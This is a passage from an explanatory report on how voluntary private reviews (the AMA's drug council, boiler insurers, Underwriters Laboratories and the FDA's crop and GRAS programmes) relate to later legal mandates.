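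The Michigan society's journal shows how uneven the ban was. *Inconsistency, Thou Art* (1907) accuses the journal of breaking its own rules and quotes two versions of its policy. The first excluded only remedies that the Council had expressly disapproved, so products the Council had never seen could still be accepted. The second allowed approved remedies and excluded any that were disapproved or advertised to the public. Another publication, the *Journal-Record*, declined the Council's guidance altogether. In *The Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry* (1907), its editor saw no reason to "run to mother's knee" for advice about which remedies to advertise.

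The Council's list also mattered to doctors directly. California's state medical journal told readers to be suspicious of any remedy missing from it. The journal said such a product might be legitimate, but that it probably was not or that its owners had exaggerated its value. Buyers in Grossman's model make the same inference about sellers who stay silent, and here it meant that products were penalized for not being listed. *Look for the Union Label* (1907) attacked the warning as the start of a boycott and objected that the Council's founders had promised that a product's absence from the list would not be held against it.

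Puckner wanted doctors to use the book in this way. If a salesman pressed a doctor to try an unfamiliar drug, the doctor could look it up and, if it was missing, ask why. The AMA was well placed to spread the habit. In most areas virtually every practising physician belonged to the local medical society, according to *The American Medical Association*, a law review study, and until 1950 members of county and state societies automatically belonged to the national association too. Doctors chose which drugs patients took, so makers needed their approval far more than the average shopper's.

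### Who paid for the review

Makers paid nothing to have their products examined. Fishbein wrote that the AMA did not permit a manufacturer to pay "one cent" for it and that the association's publications, mainly the journal, funded the work. But the journal's income came partly from advertising, and drug makers bought much of it. The industry was therefore indirectly helping to fund its reviewer, and the AMA lost a possible advertiser each time the Council refused a product.

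As early as 1910, *After All, What?!* mocked the number of advertisements in the AMA's journal and suggested that manufacturers had learned to "stand in" with the association to protect their business. It also said that many of the advertisements did not indicate what the products contained. If so, readers could not check the composition from the advertisement and had to trust the Council's examination.

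A more serious criticism is that the AMA grew closer to the drug industry after 1924. *Diabetic Bread, Goat Milk Formula, Soda, Sun Lamps, and Cigarettes*, from the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, draws on the historian Peter Swenson, who describes the industry as one of the AMA's bitterest enemies until the 1920s. George Simmons, the editor who announced the Council, compared working with drug advertisers to Faust's bargain with the devil. Under Fishbein, the Center says, drug advertising paid for a growing share of the association's expenses, and he cultivated close ties with drug company executives.

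The Center also points out that a rule meant to protect patients could enrich the reviewer. The AMA's Committee on Foods, which ran a similar scheme, required makers of infant formula to advertise only to the medical profession, and formula became one of the journal's most advertised products. The Council's ban on advertising medicines to the public probably had a similar effect, since makers that wanted acceptance had to spend their advertising budgets on reaching doctors. This doesn't prove that the Council went easier on heavy advertisers.

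### Why the seal ended

In 1955, the AMA ended its Seal of Acceptance, the mark that accepted products could carry. Workload, fear of lawsuits, pressure from manufacturers and the association's need for advertising could all have contributed to the decision.

The best evidence for workload comes from *New and Nonofficial Remedies*, an account that Stormont, the Council's secretary, published in May 1953. New drugs were arriving so fast that the annual book was out of date in some respects as soon as it appeared. Part of the Council's original job had also become less urgent, because doctors now relied on manufacturers and legal regulators for purity and potency. But two years before the AMA gave up the seal, Stormont reported that firms increasingly saw the need for acceptance. Useful drugs were still sometimes missing because their makers had not bothered to submit them, though this was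 becoming less common.

The Council had reason to fear lawsuits, because it named products and published their faults, and it might also have been blamed if a drug it accepted injured someone. But it had been publishing refusals for decades, so fear of lawsuits explains the timing only if the risk had recently grown.

Manufacturers had a more specific grievance in the 1950s. Some wondered why the Council accepted so few products that combined several drugs in fixed proportions. The Council disliked these mixtures because a doctor could not adjust one ingredient without changing the others. Stormont gave the example of phenobarbital with atropine, where a patient was likely to get too much or too little of one of them. Meanwhile the industry was selling more mixtures. *Administered Prices*, the 1961 report on the drug industry by Senator Estes Kefauver's antitrust subcommittee, quotes the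 infectious disease specialist Maxwell Finland, who said there were perhaps more than 100 antibiotic mixtures on the market and doubted that any could be justified. As long as the journal required the Council's acceptance, it had to turn away advertising for products like these.

The journal earned $34,000 from advertising in 1899, according to *Rockefeller, the Flexner Report, and the American Medical Association*, an article hostile to the AMA. By 1963 the association was earning $10.1 million from advertisements in its twelve scientific journals and its magazine for the public, as Ruge reports in *Regulation of Prescription Drug Advertising*. These figures are too far apart to show how ending the seal affected the AMA's income. Because drug advertising was growing anyway, a fair test would compare the AMA's advertising income just before and after 1955 with that of journals that had never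 required acceptance.

The AMA did sometimes turn down advertising money. In 1954 it stopped taking advertisements for tobacco and alcohol, which cost it about $115,000 a year, according to TIME's *Out with the Weed*. But that was only about 1 percent of what its publications earned from advertising in 1963, and refusing drug makers' advertisements would have cost it much more.

Workload was a good reason to simplify the review or hire more staff, but a weaker reason to stop requiring acceptance before advertising. That requirement was the source of the Council's influence and the part of the scheme that cost the AMA money. The critics' financial explanation therefore seems at least partly right, though the evidence for it is circumstantial.

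The change mattered because, as Ruge explains, before 1962 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controlled the labelling of prescription drugs but not their advertisements in journals. The Federal Trade Commission had little power over advertisements aimed only at doctors, on the theory that doctors could judge the claims for themselves. The content of an advertisement could therefore depend on where it ran. A psychiatrist told Kefauver's subcommittee about two advertisements for the antidepressant Niamid that appeared in different journals in the same month. Both used the same picture, but one warned doctors to keep possible liver reactions in mind, while the other stressed the drug's safety and left the warning out.

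### What the law took over

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee sold sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in the poison diethylene glycol. More than 100 people died. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. The AMA's laboratory identified the poison after the deaths began. The Council had not accepted the product, but the company did not need its acceptance to sell it.

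The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required makers to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The law did not require proof that the drug worked, so the Council remained the main outside judge of effectiveness for firms that chose to apply.

The next major change began with Kefauver's effort to make drugs cheaper. His bill lacked support in the Senate, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases. Then the public learned that thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for morning sickness, had caused severe deformities in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. The FDA had not approved it for sale, but its prospective American distributor had given it to doctors as an experimental drug. In October 1962 Congress passed a heavily revised bill that dropped most of the measures on price competition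 and required makers to prove that their drugs were effective. The disaster explains the bill's passage better than it explains the effectiveness requirement, because the problem with thalidomide was its safety.

Much of the 1962 law resembles the Council's rules. The Council had policed therapeutic claims, and the law gave the FDA authority over prescription drug advertising. The Council had also objected to fanciful names for old drugs, and the law required promotional material to show a drug's established name with its brand name, in type at least half as large. Puckner had written in 1919 that the Council "might safely disband" if the law forced makers to use properly descriptive names and doctors to understand them.

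Over half a century, the Council had shown that outside experts could demand a drug's composition, question its maker's claims and re-examine old decisions. Through Wiley and Kebler, it also had early links to the government office that later became the FDA. This makes it a likely model for parts of the law, but the resemblance alone doesn't show how much legislators borrowed, and it took a disaster to get each law through Congress. By the 1960s, however, Ruge found that the AMA generally supported the industry against the FDA and urged doctors to prescribe by brand name.

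## How did insurers' tests of boilers and electrical goods become law?

The American Medical Association could keep a drug out of its journal but lost nothing when a bad drug hurt someone. Insurers, by contrast, had to pay when a boiler burst or a building burned. US insurers set up voluntary inspection of steam boilers in 1866 and of electrical goods in 1894. Lawmakers later made both compulsory, largely by adopting private standards and letting private inspectors keep doing the inspections.

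### Inspection with a policy attached

In 1855, British mill owners founded an association in Manchester whose engineers inspected members' boilers, but it did not cover losses from explosions, according to *Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*. Another British company combined inspection with an insurance policy in 1859, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the combination to the United States in 1866. According to Munich Re, which now owns Hartford Steam Boiler, the founders thought insurance would give boiler owners an incentive to accept inspection and would guarantee that the inspection was good.

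Suppose a policy covers $20,000 of damage, and a boiler that has been inspected only quickly has a 2 in 1,000 chance of exploding in a year. A thorough inspection costs the insurer $15 more and halves that chance. This saves $20 in expected claims, so the insurer has a reason to do it. An inspector who collects a fee but pays no claims would save $15 by skipping the thorough inspection.

An insurer's incentive is to prevent only the losses it covers. Suppose an explosion would also do $80,000 of harm to workers and neighbours that the policy doesn't cover. A further test costing $30 would remove the remaining 1 in 1,000 risk and so prevent $100 of expected harm. The insurer would save only $20 of that, so it would not pay for the test. An insurer can also accept a known danger and charge a higher premium for it.

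Hartford inspected seriously. In April 1869 it had 2,500 boilers under its care, and when a plate ruptured on one in Providence, it sent an inspector at once and paid for the repair, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*. HackerNoon's *The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company* (2023), which reprints the company's figures, records that Hartford's inspectors examined 1,030 boilers in January 1871 and found 431 defects, 163 of them dangerous. The company's journal, The Locomotive, listed 8,746 defects for a single month in late 1889, of which 681 were dangerous. The share of defects that were dangerous had fallen from 38 percent to 8 percent, perhaps because boilers had improved or because inspectors had begun recording more trivial faults.

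### What the explosion figures can prove

Hartford also counted boiler explosions across the country. In 1880 it recorded 170, which killed 259 people and injured 555, according to Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. The handbook *Steam* lists 198 explosions in 1887, which killed or badly hurt 652 people, and gives about the same average over ten years. It adds that many explosions doubtless went unrecorded.

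These totals are a poor guide to whether inspection worked. If the number of boilers was growing, a steady count of explosions means that the average boiler was becoming safer, but the cause could have been better steel rather than inspection. A fairer test would compare explosion rates for insured and uninsured boilers of the same age and type, though careful owners may have been more likely to buy insurance. The lists of defects are better evidence, since a dangerous fault that an owner repaired could no longer cause an explosion, but they don't show how many of those faults would have killed anyone.

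### The flaw that inspectors could not see

On November 22, 1897, a four-year-old boiler exploded at an elevator works in Rochester, New York. The explosion killed the fireman and Patrick Shields, a Hartford inspector who had been in the room for less than five minutes. In a letter that American Machinist printed, Hartford's president, J. M. Allen, blamed a crack hidden in a lap joint, where one plate overlaps the next. He thought no inspection "save cutting the boiler to pieces" could have found it.

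Hartford believed the cause was the way boiler makers hammered the edges of the plates into place, which could start a crack that grew as the pressure rose and fell. The company had protested at boiler works and sent printed warnings to makers across the country, but it went on insuring boilers with lap joints.

One of these boilers heated the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. A Hartford inspector examined the boiler in the maker's shop in 1891, before it entered service, and tested it with water at 150 pounds per square inch. The last internal inspection, on December 28, 1904, found no defects. Staff fired the boiler up again on March 19, 1905, and it exploded the next morning. The building collapsed and caught fire, and 58 people died.

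The Locomotive's *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905) attributed the disaster to a lap-joint crack. Hartford published the journal and had an interest in clearing the inspector, but five boiler experts, including two state inspectors, testified at the inquest that no known test could reveal such a crack. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors, in a centenary account, says instead that the boiler overheated, and reports that the factory's chief engineer had never trusted it. The Locomotive gave fairly strong evidence against low water, a common cause of overheating, because a safety plug designed to melt in that condition was still intact.

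The district attorney found nobody criminally responsible and put the moral blame on whoever had invented the lap-joint boiler. Hartford had a financial reason to find the crack but no test that could detect it. It could have refused to insure the design, but competitors would probably have taken the customers it turned away, since three of the experts at the inquest were inspectors for boiler insurance companies. A legal ban would have applied to every insurer and boiler maker.

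### From one state's rules to a national code

Massachusetts already had state boiler inspectors and required the safety plug. The National Board says that after two years of legislative work, the state set up a Board of Boiler Rules to regulate how firms built, repaired and maintained boilers. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), instead credits the society with assembling the five-person board in 1906 and drafting a short document that the legislature endorsed. In both accounts, private experts and the state worked together. The rules limited cast-iron systems to 25 pounds per square inch and set requirements for plugs and rivets.

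The state also lacked information that insurers had. A 1907 Massachusetts House bill, *An Act To Require Boiler Insurance Companies To Make A Detailed Return*, would have required insurers to report their inspections of all insured boilers to the chief of the district police.

The rules did not end explosions. In December 1910 a boiler explosion at an ice company near Pittsfield, Massachusetts, killed 17 people, according to US Deadly Events' *Boiler explosion, Morewood Lake Ice Company, south of Pittsfield, MA*.

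A manufacturer that sold boilers in several states could now face different rules in each. ASME produced the first edition of its Boiler Code in 1914, and the National Board dates the first nationwide rules to 1915. The code was a private document, so it bound nobody until a state adopted it. In Maine, a 1925 bill proposed a board of boiler rules, and the Maine Legislature's *An Act Revising Laws Relating to Boilers and Unfired Steam Pressure Vessels* (1957) would have made the state's rules follow the ASME code, including its amendments, as nearly as practicable. A later Maine bill defined a "special inspector" as an insurance company's employee whom the state had authorised, so insurers kept inspecting boilers, now under a public licence.

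The code could also rule out a design. Jim Templin, a steam enthusiast commenting on an online reprint of The Locomotive's article, writes that from 1914 new boilers had to use butt straps, in which the plates meet edge to edge under riveted strips. Templin thinks the real problem was not the banned design but punching the rivet holes, which hardened the metal around them. If so, the rule worked indirectly, by regulating the type of joint, which an inspector could check more easily than how the maker had cut the holes.

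South Carolina did not pass a boiler law until 2005. By the National Board's count, 27 legislators had introduced 20 bills over 30 years, and the first 19 died in committee. Commercial users of boilers and other pressure equipment opposed them, and a single senator could block a bill. Supporters had no accident statistics for the state, because without a law nobody had to report accidents.

In 2003 boiler companies worried about the state's equipment asked the National Board for help. The bill that finally passed left out pressure vessels, such as compressed-air tanks, whose users had resisted most. That concession had removed the opposition, and the state senate had passed the bill, before an explosion killed a boiler operator, Tommy Jarvis. His death sped the bill up. His family lobbied for it, and the governor let it become law without signing it.

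### Fire insurers and electrical goods

William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected installations at the 1893 world's fair in Chicago. The fair had no major electrical fire (UL Research Institutes, *Our History*). Two insurers' associations then paid for a small laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Merrill started with $350 of equipment and signed the first test report on March 24, 1894 (UL Research Institutes, *129 Years*).

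Sharing a laboratory made sense for fire insurers, because one faulty type of switch could burn buildings that many of them covered, and separate tests would have been wasteful. But the insurers behind UL paid the claims, so UL had a less direct incentive to be accurate than Hartford did. Fire insurers also had little financial reason to worry about a product that electrocuted people without starting a fire.

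UL tested a sample of a product and listed the product if it passed, so a maker could submit a good sample and then ship something worse. In 1905 UL issued its first label, for a fire extinguisher, and Merrill began regular inspections at the maker's plant, according to the company history *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*. By then UL had a budget of $300,000 and had published 7,500 reports.

According to an early speech on behalf of UL, reprinted in Building Code Resource Library's *Fire Protection History Part 91.00* (2012), inspectors visited about 1,000 factories in about 100 industries, daily or as often as necessary. They labelled only goods that matched the sample UL had tested, and in some industries they also checked labelled goods that had left the factory.

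Local law gave the UL label much of its force. Local authorities adopted model codes, including the National Electrical Code, from the National Fire Protection Association, a private body. Someone then had to approve the equipment in each building, and the authorities enforcing the codes had always relied on independent testing to do so, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, wrote in the Federal Register in 1988. A manufacturer could lawfully skip UL's test in places without such a code, but one that sold nationally had a strong reason to take it. Harvey Hubbell, a maker of electrical products, told OSHA that its files showed a relationship with UL going back to 1907.

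UL later came to rely less on insurers for money. SuperMoney's *Underwriters Laboratories* describes UL as funded by fees from the manufacturers whose products it certified, and reports that it created a for-profit subsidiary, UL LLC, in 2012. That company took over testing and certification. Since 2022 there have been three UL organisations, and the one that does the testing, UL Solutions, sold shares to the public in 2024. UL's original backers had to pay for fires, so they lost money when it missed a dangerous fault, whereas its later clients paid it for approvals. UL still had a reputation to protect, but that is a weaker check than the insurers' direct losses.

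### How two laboratories got into federal rules

Congress created OSHA in 1970, which took many of its safety rules from existing fire and electrical codes. Employers could use certain equipment only if a "nationally recognized testing laboratory" had approved it. OSHA did not define the term but gave two examples, UL and Factory Mutual, a laboratory that belonged to a group of fire insurers. For some products, it named only those two. In 1973, OSHA published a procedure for accrediting other laboratories but never put it into effect.

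MET, a small Baltimore laboratory, applied in 1974 and waited 15 years. Compliance Engineering's *Lenny and Goliath* (1995) gives MET's side of the story. The Federal Trade Commission complained to OSHA twice in the 1970s about the lack of competition. MET sued in 1982 and won a settlement, then sued again in 1987 when OSHA missed its deadline. By then OSHA had conceded that its rules had created a "duopoly" and that it had shelved the 1973 procedure partly because of the cost. A federal judge gave the agency 120 days to finish a new rule.

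OSHA's *Safety Testing* (1988) removed the names of UL and Factory Mutual from 23 provisions. Any laboratory could then apply for recognition if it had the equipment and staff to test a given product, inspected production at the factory, was completely independent of the makers and users of the products it tested, and had fair procedures for handling complaints. MET received recognition in May 1989.

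UL and Factory Mutual kept an advantage because the rule recognised them for five years without review. MET had to ask OSHA before it could use a new test standard, which could take months or years, while UL could start at once. UL had also begun programmes that accepted some test data from its customers. An OSHA auditor concluded that several of these programmes appeared to go beyond what the agency allowed. MET sued a third time, and in February 1995 the court ordered OSHA to finish reviewing UL and Factory Mutual. The next month OSHA reinterpreted its rule broadly enough to allow what UL was doing. OSHA had no proof that UL's programmes had endangered anyone, and it could not easily shut down a laboratory that certified most of the country's electrical goods.

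By 1995 OSHA had recognized more than ten laboratories. Compliance Engineering reported lower costs and much shorter waits, though UL still had at least 80 percent of the market for listing appliances and well over 90 percent for components. We can't tell from these figures whether competition made testing more lenient, as it can in Lerner and Tirole's model of firms that shop for a reviewer. OSHA can withdraw recognition from a laboratory that falls short, as it did with Applied Research Laboratories in 2008, according to ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008).

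### What turned the tests into law

In 1869 Scientific American's *Boiler Explosions* called for compulsory inspection and complained that existing state laws were so inefficient "as almost to amount to nothing". Massachusetts acted after 58 people died in a single accident at Brockton. Boilers had killed more than four times as many people in 1880, but in scattered accidents, often in small mills. The federal drug laws also followed disasters, but no single accident seems to have prompted OSHA's electrical rules.

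After a disaster, legislators who want to act still have to decide what to require. For boilers, Hartford and the engineers had spent decades working that out. Munich Re's *If it were just insurance, it wouldn’t be HSB* says that the company's "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for design and manufacture. That is a company's account of itself, but the later laws did rely heavily on private rules. OSHA went further and named the private laboratories in its own rules.

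A law is easier to pass when many firms already meet the standard, because those firms lose little. They may even gain, since the law forces their competitors to bear the same costs. The evidence for that motive is mixed. Boiler companies did press for South Carolina's law, but they may have wanted the extra repair work a law brings. In the years before the 1914 code, some manufacturers and railway managers opposed boiler regulation. The electrical manufacturers' association told OSHA that it supported outside testing where users required it, a weaker position than asking for a mandate.

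In Segerson and Miceli's model, firms accept a voluntary standard to avoid legislation. With boilers and electrical goods, voluntary work made legislation easier because it gave lawmakers a tested standard and people trained to apply it. But both schemes became law, so they cannot show how often these conditions lead to a mandate. Estimating that would also require counting the schemes that met the conditions and stayed voluntary.

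### Wider coverage, slower revision

The main benefit of making inspection a legal requirement was that it covered more boilers. Hartford could inspect only the boilers of owners who bought its policies. South Carolina's law requires yearly inspections of high-pressure boilers whether or not the owner has insurance, and it accepts an insurer's certificate as proof. But it exempts boilers on farms and in small apartment houses from inspection, and it exempts power stations and factories from its other requirements if they file an inspection report on time.

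Tests became slower to revise once they were written into law. A private laboratory can replace a test when it finds a better one, but an agency that has written the test into a regulation must go through formal rulemaking to change it. In 1988, OSHA's welding rules still referred employers to a UL standard from 1956 and a manufacturers' standard from 1962.

Legislators can avoid this by adopting whatever edition of a private code is current, as South Carolina did for new boilers. The committee that writes the code then has considerable power over what the law requires. In 1982 the Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law after members of its boiler committee, one of them an executive at a rival manufacturer, used an official interpretation of the code to cast doubt on a competitor's safety device. A consumer affairs expert cited the case when urging OSHA to make laboratories handle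 complaints fairly.

OSHA compromised in 1988. Laboratories could use established private standards even if OSHA had not written them into its rules, but users, consumers and public authorities, as well as industry, generally had to have a say in drafting them. OSHA could still reject a standard that would make workers less safe.

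## Why do firms use one voluntary FDA review and bypass another?

The FDA runs two voluntary reviews of new foods under the same federal statute. Nearly all developers of genetically modified crops have used the first, a consultation that grew out of a 1992 agency policy. The second is for food ingredients. Makers can notify the agency that an ingredient is "generally recognised as safe" (GRAS), but many sell the ingredient without doing so.

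Both programmes concern the same legal question. Since 1958 a maker has needed the FDA's approval before adding a new substance to food, unless qualified experts generally recognise the intended use as safe. The same test applies to a new protein that a crop makes from a gene its developer added. In either case the firm may decide for itself that its product is exempt.

### How a crop consultation works

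FDA's *Premarket Notice Concerning Bioengineered Foods* (2001) describes the process. A developer first meets FDA staff to work out which questions its crop raises, such as whether it contains a new allergen or more of a natural toxin than usual. When the developer believes it has enough data to answer these questions, it sends the FDA a summary of its own safety assessment, which agency scientists evaluate. The consultation is complete once no safety or regulatory issues remain, according to the procedures in FindLaw's *Guide On Consultation Procedures*.

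Calgene, which developed the Flavr Savr tomato, was an early applicant. Its tomatoes carried a gene for an enzyme that confers resistance to two antibiotics, and the FDA had never evaluated such an enzyme in food. Calgene's consultation led to a formal petition, and in May 1994 the agency approved the enzyme as a food additive.

Most consultations end with a letter instead of an approval. In the letter, the FDA typically records its understanding that the developer has found its food to be as safe as ordinary versions, and says it has no further questions. The agency also reminds the developer of its continuing duty to sell safe and lawful food. It lists every completed consultation in a public inventory, *Final Biotechnology Consultations*.

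By January 2001 the FDA had completed about 45 consultations, and it believed that every developer with a modified crop on the US market had consulted it first. The total had reached 184 by April 2019, according to Daily Intake's *FDA Encourages Participation in Voluntary Plant Biotechnology Consultation Program* (2019). The FDA cannot easily count products that nobody has told it about, so its belief that every developer took part rests partly on trust.

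High participation did not guarantee a thorough review. The Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), a consumer group, examined 14 of the 53 data summaries that the FDA had reviewed by then. According to CSPI's *Plugging the holes in biotech food safety*, Monsanto, Ciba-Geigy and Dow AgroSciences each declined to give the agency data it had requested about insect-resistant corn. CSPI thought the crops already on sale appeared safe but doubted that the process could handle more complex ones. Congress's auditor, the GAO, pointed to a related weakness in *Genetically Modified Foods* (2002) and recommended that the FDA randomly verify companies' test data.

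Some of the safety benefit came from developers' own tests. One company put a Brazil nut gene into soybeans to make better animal feed, then found that people with Brazil nut allergies also reacted to the soybeans. It never sold the seed. The FDA cited the case as a reason it needed to know about new crops, but the company had found this serious hazard by itself.

### Why crop developers come forward

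The first 45 or so consultations involved only three universities and 11 companies, most of them multinationals with hundreds of millions of dollars in annual sales. With so few developers, one that skipped the review would have been conspicuous. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) also published a list of field trials, so a new crop usually left a public record before it reached the market, though tracing it took some effort. Years later, Congress's auditors found that the USDA and the FDA had no formal way to share information that could support early safety reviews of crops in field trials, according to FoodNavigator's *Greater vigilance needed for GE crops* (2008).

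Grain companies have their own reason to ask for evidence that regulators are satisfied with a crop before accepting it. Grain elevators mix corn or soybeans from many farms, and buyers cannot separate out one unwanted variety afterwards, so accepting a doubtful crop puts whole shipments at risk.

Export markets give developers of modified crops more reason to consult the FDA. In August 2006 the USDA announced that traces of an unauthorised modified rice had mixed with conventional supplies, and several trading partners refused US rice, which shows how much one variety can hurt a whole industry's exports. That rice had escaped from regulated trials, so the episode is weak evidence of how buyers would treat a developer that deliberately skipped the FDA. Some importing countries also require their own approval of modified crops. A developer that wants to sell there has to assemble much of the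 safety evidence anyway, so consulting the FDA adds little work.

The FDA can act against an unsafe food whether or not its maker consulted the agency. It can ask a court to have the food seized or its distribution stopped, and the people responsible can face criminal prosecution. A developer that consults learns of any objections while it can still change the crop. The FDA also says on its web page *Programs on Food from New Plant Varieties* that it "anticipates" that a developer commercialising a modified variety will take part.

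The paperwork was cheap compared with these risks. In 2001 the FDA estimated that a firm that had never intended to consult would spend $21,411 preparing a notice and keeping the records, based on 274.5 hours at $78 an hour. The FDA left out the cost of the safety data because the firm needed similar data to be sure its food was legal. A completed consultation also had some value in court. Cochran describes it in a law journal as a credential showing that the developer met the prevailing standard of care.

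### Ingredients that nobody has to report

To use the GRAS exemption, a maker must have evidence of a "reasonable certainty of no harm", the same standard as for an approved additive. The essential safety data must be public, and qualified experts must generally accept them. But the maker can choose the experts, keep their report private and start selling. The FDA proposed a voluntary notice system in 1997 and received the first notice in 1998.

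Even makers that send notices to the FDA rely heavily on experts they choose themselves. *Conflicts of Interest in Approvals of Additives to Food Determined to Be Generally Recognized as Safe* (Neltner and colleagues, 2013) examined 451 notices from 1997 to 2012. An employee of the manufacturer made the safety assessment in 22.4 percent of cases, an employee of a consulting firm picked by the manufacturer in 13.3 percent, and an expert panel chosen by the manufacturer or its consultant in the other 64.3 percent. One person sat on 128 of the 290 panels. These figures show that the experts had conflicts of interest, but not that their conclusions were wrong. They also cover only makers willing to show their work to the FDA.

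If FDA staff raise doubts about a notice, the maker can avoid an unwelcome answer by asking them to stop evaluating it. The agency then closes the file without a finding. FDA's economic analysis of its latest proposal, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, gives the outcomes up to March 2025.

| Outcome | Human food | Animal food |
|---|---|---|
| FDA had no questions | 924 (75%) | 37 (49%) |
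| Maker asked FDA to stop | 203 (16%) | 28 (37%) |
| FDA found the basis insufficient | 17 (1%) | 6 (8%) |
| Still pending | 90 (7%) | 4 (5%) |
| Total | 1,234 | 75 |

For human food, there were about 12 withdrawals for every adverse finding. Some makers may have withdrawn to collect more data and try again, so the 203 withdrawals were not necessarily all attempts to avoid a refusal. Withdrawal does not itself oblige a maker to stop selling the ingredient. The threat of an objection may have ended many more reviews than adverse findings did, so counting only those findings would make it seem that FDA staff almost never object.

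Nobody knows how many ingredients bypass the programme. *Generally Recognized as Secret* (2014), a report by the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, identified 275 chemicals that 56 companies appeared to be marketing based on safety decisions they had not reported to the FDA. The true number is probably much higher, because the NRDC could count only what outsiders could find. The FDA's analysis uses a range of 1,000 to 3,000. The lower figure comes from a 2011 study that included interviews with people in the food industry, and the upper figure is an assumption.

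If the midpoint of 2,000 is right, makers have sent notices for about 40 percent of the substances they considered GRAS. The share is 57 percent using the FDA's low figure and 30 percent using its high one. These calculations count withdrawn notices as participation and leave out most flavourings, which an expert panel of the flavour manufacturers' association reviews privately. The panel has evaluated 3,016 substances, and 1,740 of them are on the market without an FDA regulation that authorises or prohibits them.

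The FDA may therefore learn about an ingredient only after people become ill. In 2022 hundreds of people reported illness after eating frozen lentil crumbles that contained tara flour, an ingredient the agency had not evaluated. The FDA never confirmed that the flour caused the illnesses, but in 2024 it concluded that tara flour did not qualify as GRAS. Congress's auditor, the GAO, had already criticised the FDA's oversight of unreported ingredients in 2010, finding that the agency had not told companies how to document their safety decisions or checked whether they made them properly.

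### One proposed mandate stalled and another is pending

In January 2001 the FDA proposed to make crop developers notify it at least 120 days before selling a new genetically modified food. It could not cite a developer that had skipped the existing voluntary consultation. It argued that a firm could do so in future, that developers were moving from traits such as herbicide resistance to changes in the food itself, and that foreign growers might not take part in a voluntary American programme. About 45 percent of the country's plant-derived food was already imported.

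The industry did not resist the proposal. In a statement carried by Just Food, the president of its trade association called it a milestone for consumer confidence. The FDA estimated that firms that already consulted it would together face extra costs of $16,604 to $67,444 a year. CSPI also wanted the rule finished, although it thought only compulsory approval would protect the public.

The FDA never adopted the proposed mandate. According to GAO, the agency had not finalised the rule by July 2008 because it believed voluntary notice was sufficient. High participation had weakened the case for a mandate, as the background-threat model would predict. But developers kept consulting the FDA after the proposal stalled, which suggests that fear of this mandate was not their main motive.

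For food ingredients, low participation in voluntary review has strengthened the case for a mandate. In March 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, directed the FDA to explore ending the practice of makers deciding that ingredients are safe without telling the agency. On August 11, 2026, the FDA published its proposal, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (GRAS), which would require makers to send a notice for each use they consider GRAS, with some exceptions. According to *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?*, a briefing by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, the proposal reversed the agency's long-standing view that compulsory notices would take too many resources.

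The proposal would still not require makers to get a licence. *Self-GRAS No More?*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, explains that they could sell an ingredient before sending the notice and while the FDA examined it. FDA officials repeated at an October webinar that the exemption from premarket approval would remain, according to Sherman's *FDA cites GRAS oversight gaps in push for mandatory notifications, requests comments* (2026).

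The penalty for not notifying the FDA also looks weak. According to Venable's *A Paradigm Shift, FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification* (2026), failing to notify would not by itself make a food illegal to sell. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* explains that it would instead move the ingredient up the FDA's list for later review. That would deter firms only if FDA staff found out about the ingredient, which is the problem the rule is supposed to solve. CSPI (2026) called the proposal an important step but objected that it lacked clear enforcement and left a major gap for the thousands of chemicals already in food. For those chemicals, makers could at first file a shorter notice without the supporting safety data.

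In early December 2026 the rule was still a proposal, open for public comment until December 9. If the FDA finalises it unchanged, it will take effect 60 days after publication, and makers will have another 18 months to comply, according to Manatt's *FDA Closing the GRAS Loophole?*. Lawyers expect a court challenge over whether the statute lets the FDA require notices. Foods that have been through the crop consultation would be exempt from the rule, according to Covington's *FDA Issues Proposed Rule on Substances Generally Recognized as Safe (GRAS)* (2026), so that older programme would remain voluntary and firms would have a new reason to use it.

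### A pilot that lacked legal authority

The FDA met a different legal limit when it tried to review software makers instead of each of their products. Its pre-certification pilot for medical software ran from 2017 to 2022 with nine volunteers: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA planned to assess a company's culture and its record on quality and safety, then give trusted companies a faster route to market. In its final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the agency concluded that it could not put the approach into practice under existing law and would need new authority from Congress to offer the faster route.

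### Which differences matter most

Crop developers take part and ingredient makers often do not. The risk of discovery is a better explanation for this difference than the FDA's enforcement powers, because the same statute covers both groups. A firm has less to fear from a seizure if the agency does not know that its product exists. A new crop appears in field trials and comes from one of a small number of developers. A new ingredient can enter a recipe unnoticed, and the FDA estimates that about 1,700 firms make substances they consider GRAS.

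Buyers probably matter as much. A food manufacturer that buys an ingredient can accept the opinion of the seller's expert panel, but a crop developer has to satisfy grain traders and foreign governments that it did not choose. In animal feed, some state regulators refuse to recognise a maker's own GRAS conclusion, and the FDA suggests that unreported substances may be less common there for that reason. Feed notices also have a much lower success rate than notices for human food, perhaps because the state regulators push weaker applicants into the programme, though the FDA's veterinary staff may also be stricter.

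Firms also care whether they can keep the benefit to themselves. Makers of food packaging materials could send GRAS notices but rarely do, because they prefer a separate FDA programme that gives the successful applicant exclusive rights. A GRAS notice rests on public data, so a competitor may be able to rely on the FDA's favourable reply without paying for its own notice. By contrast, a crop developer usually owns the genetic change that its letter covers.

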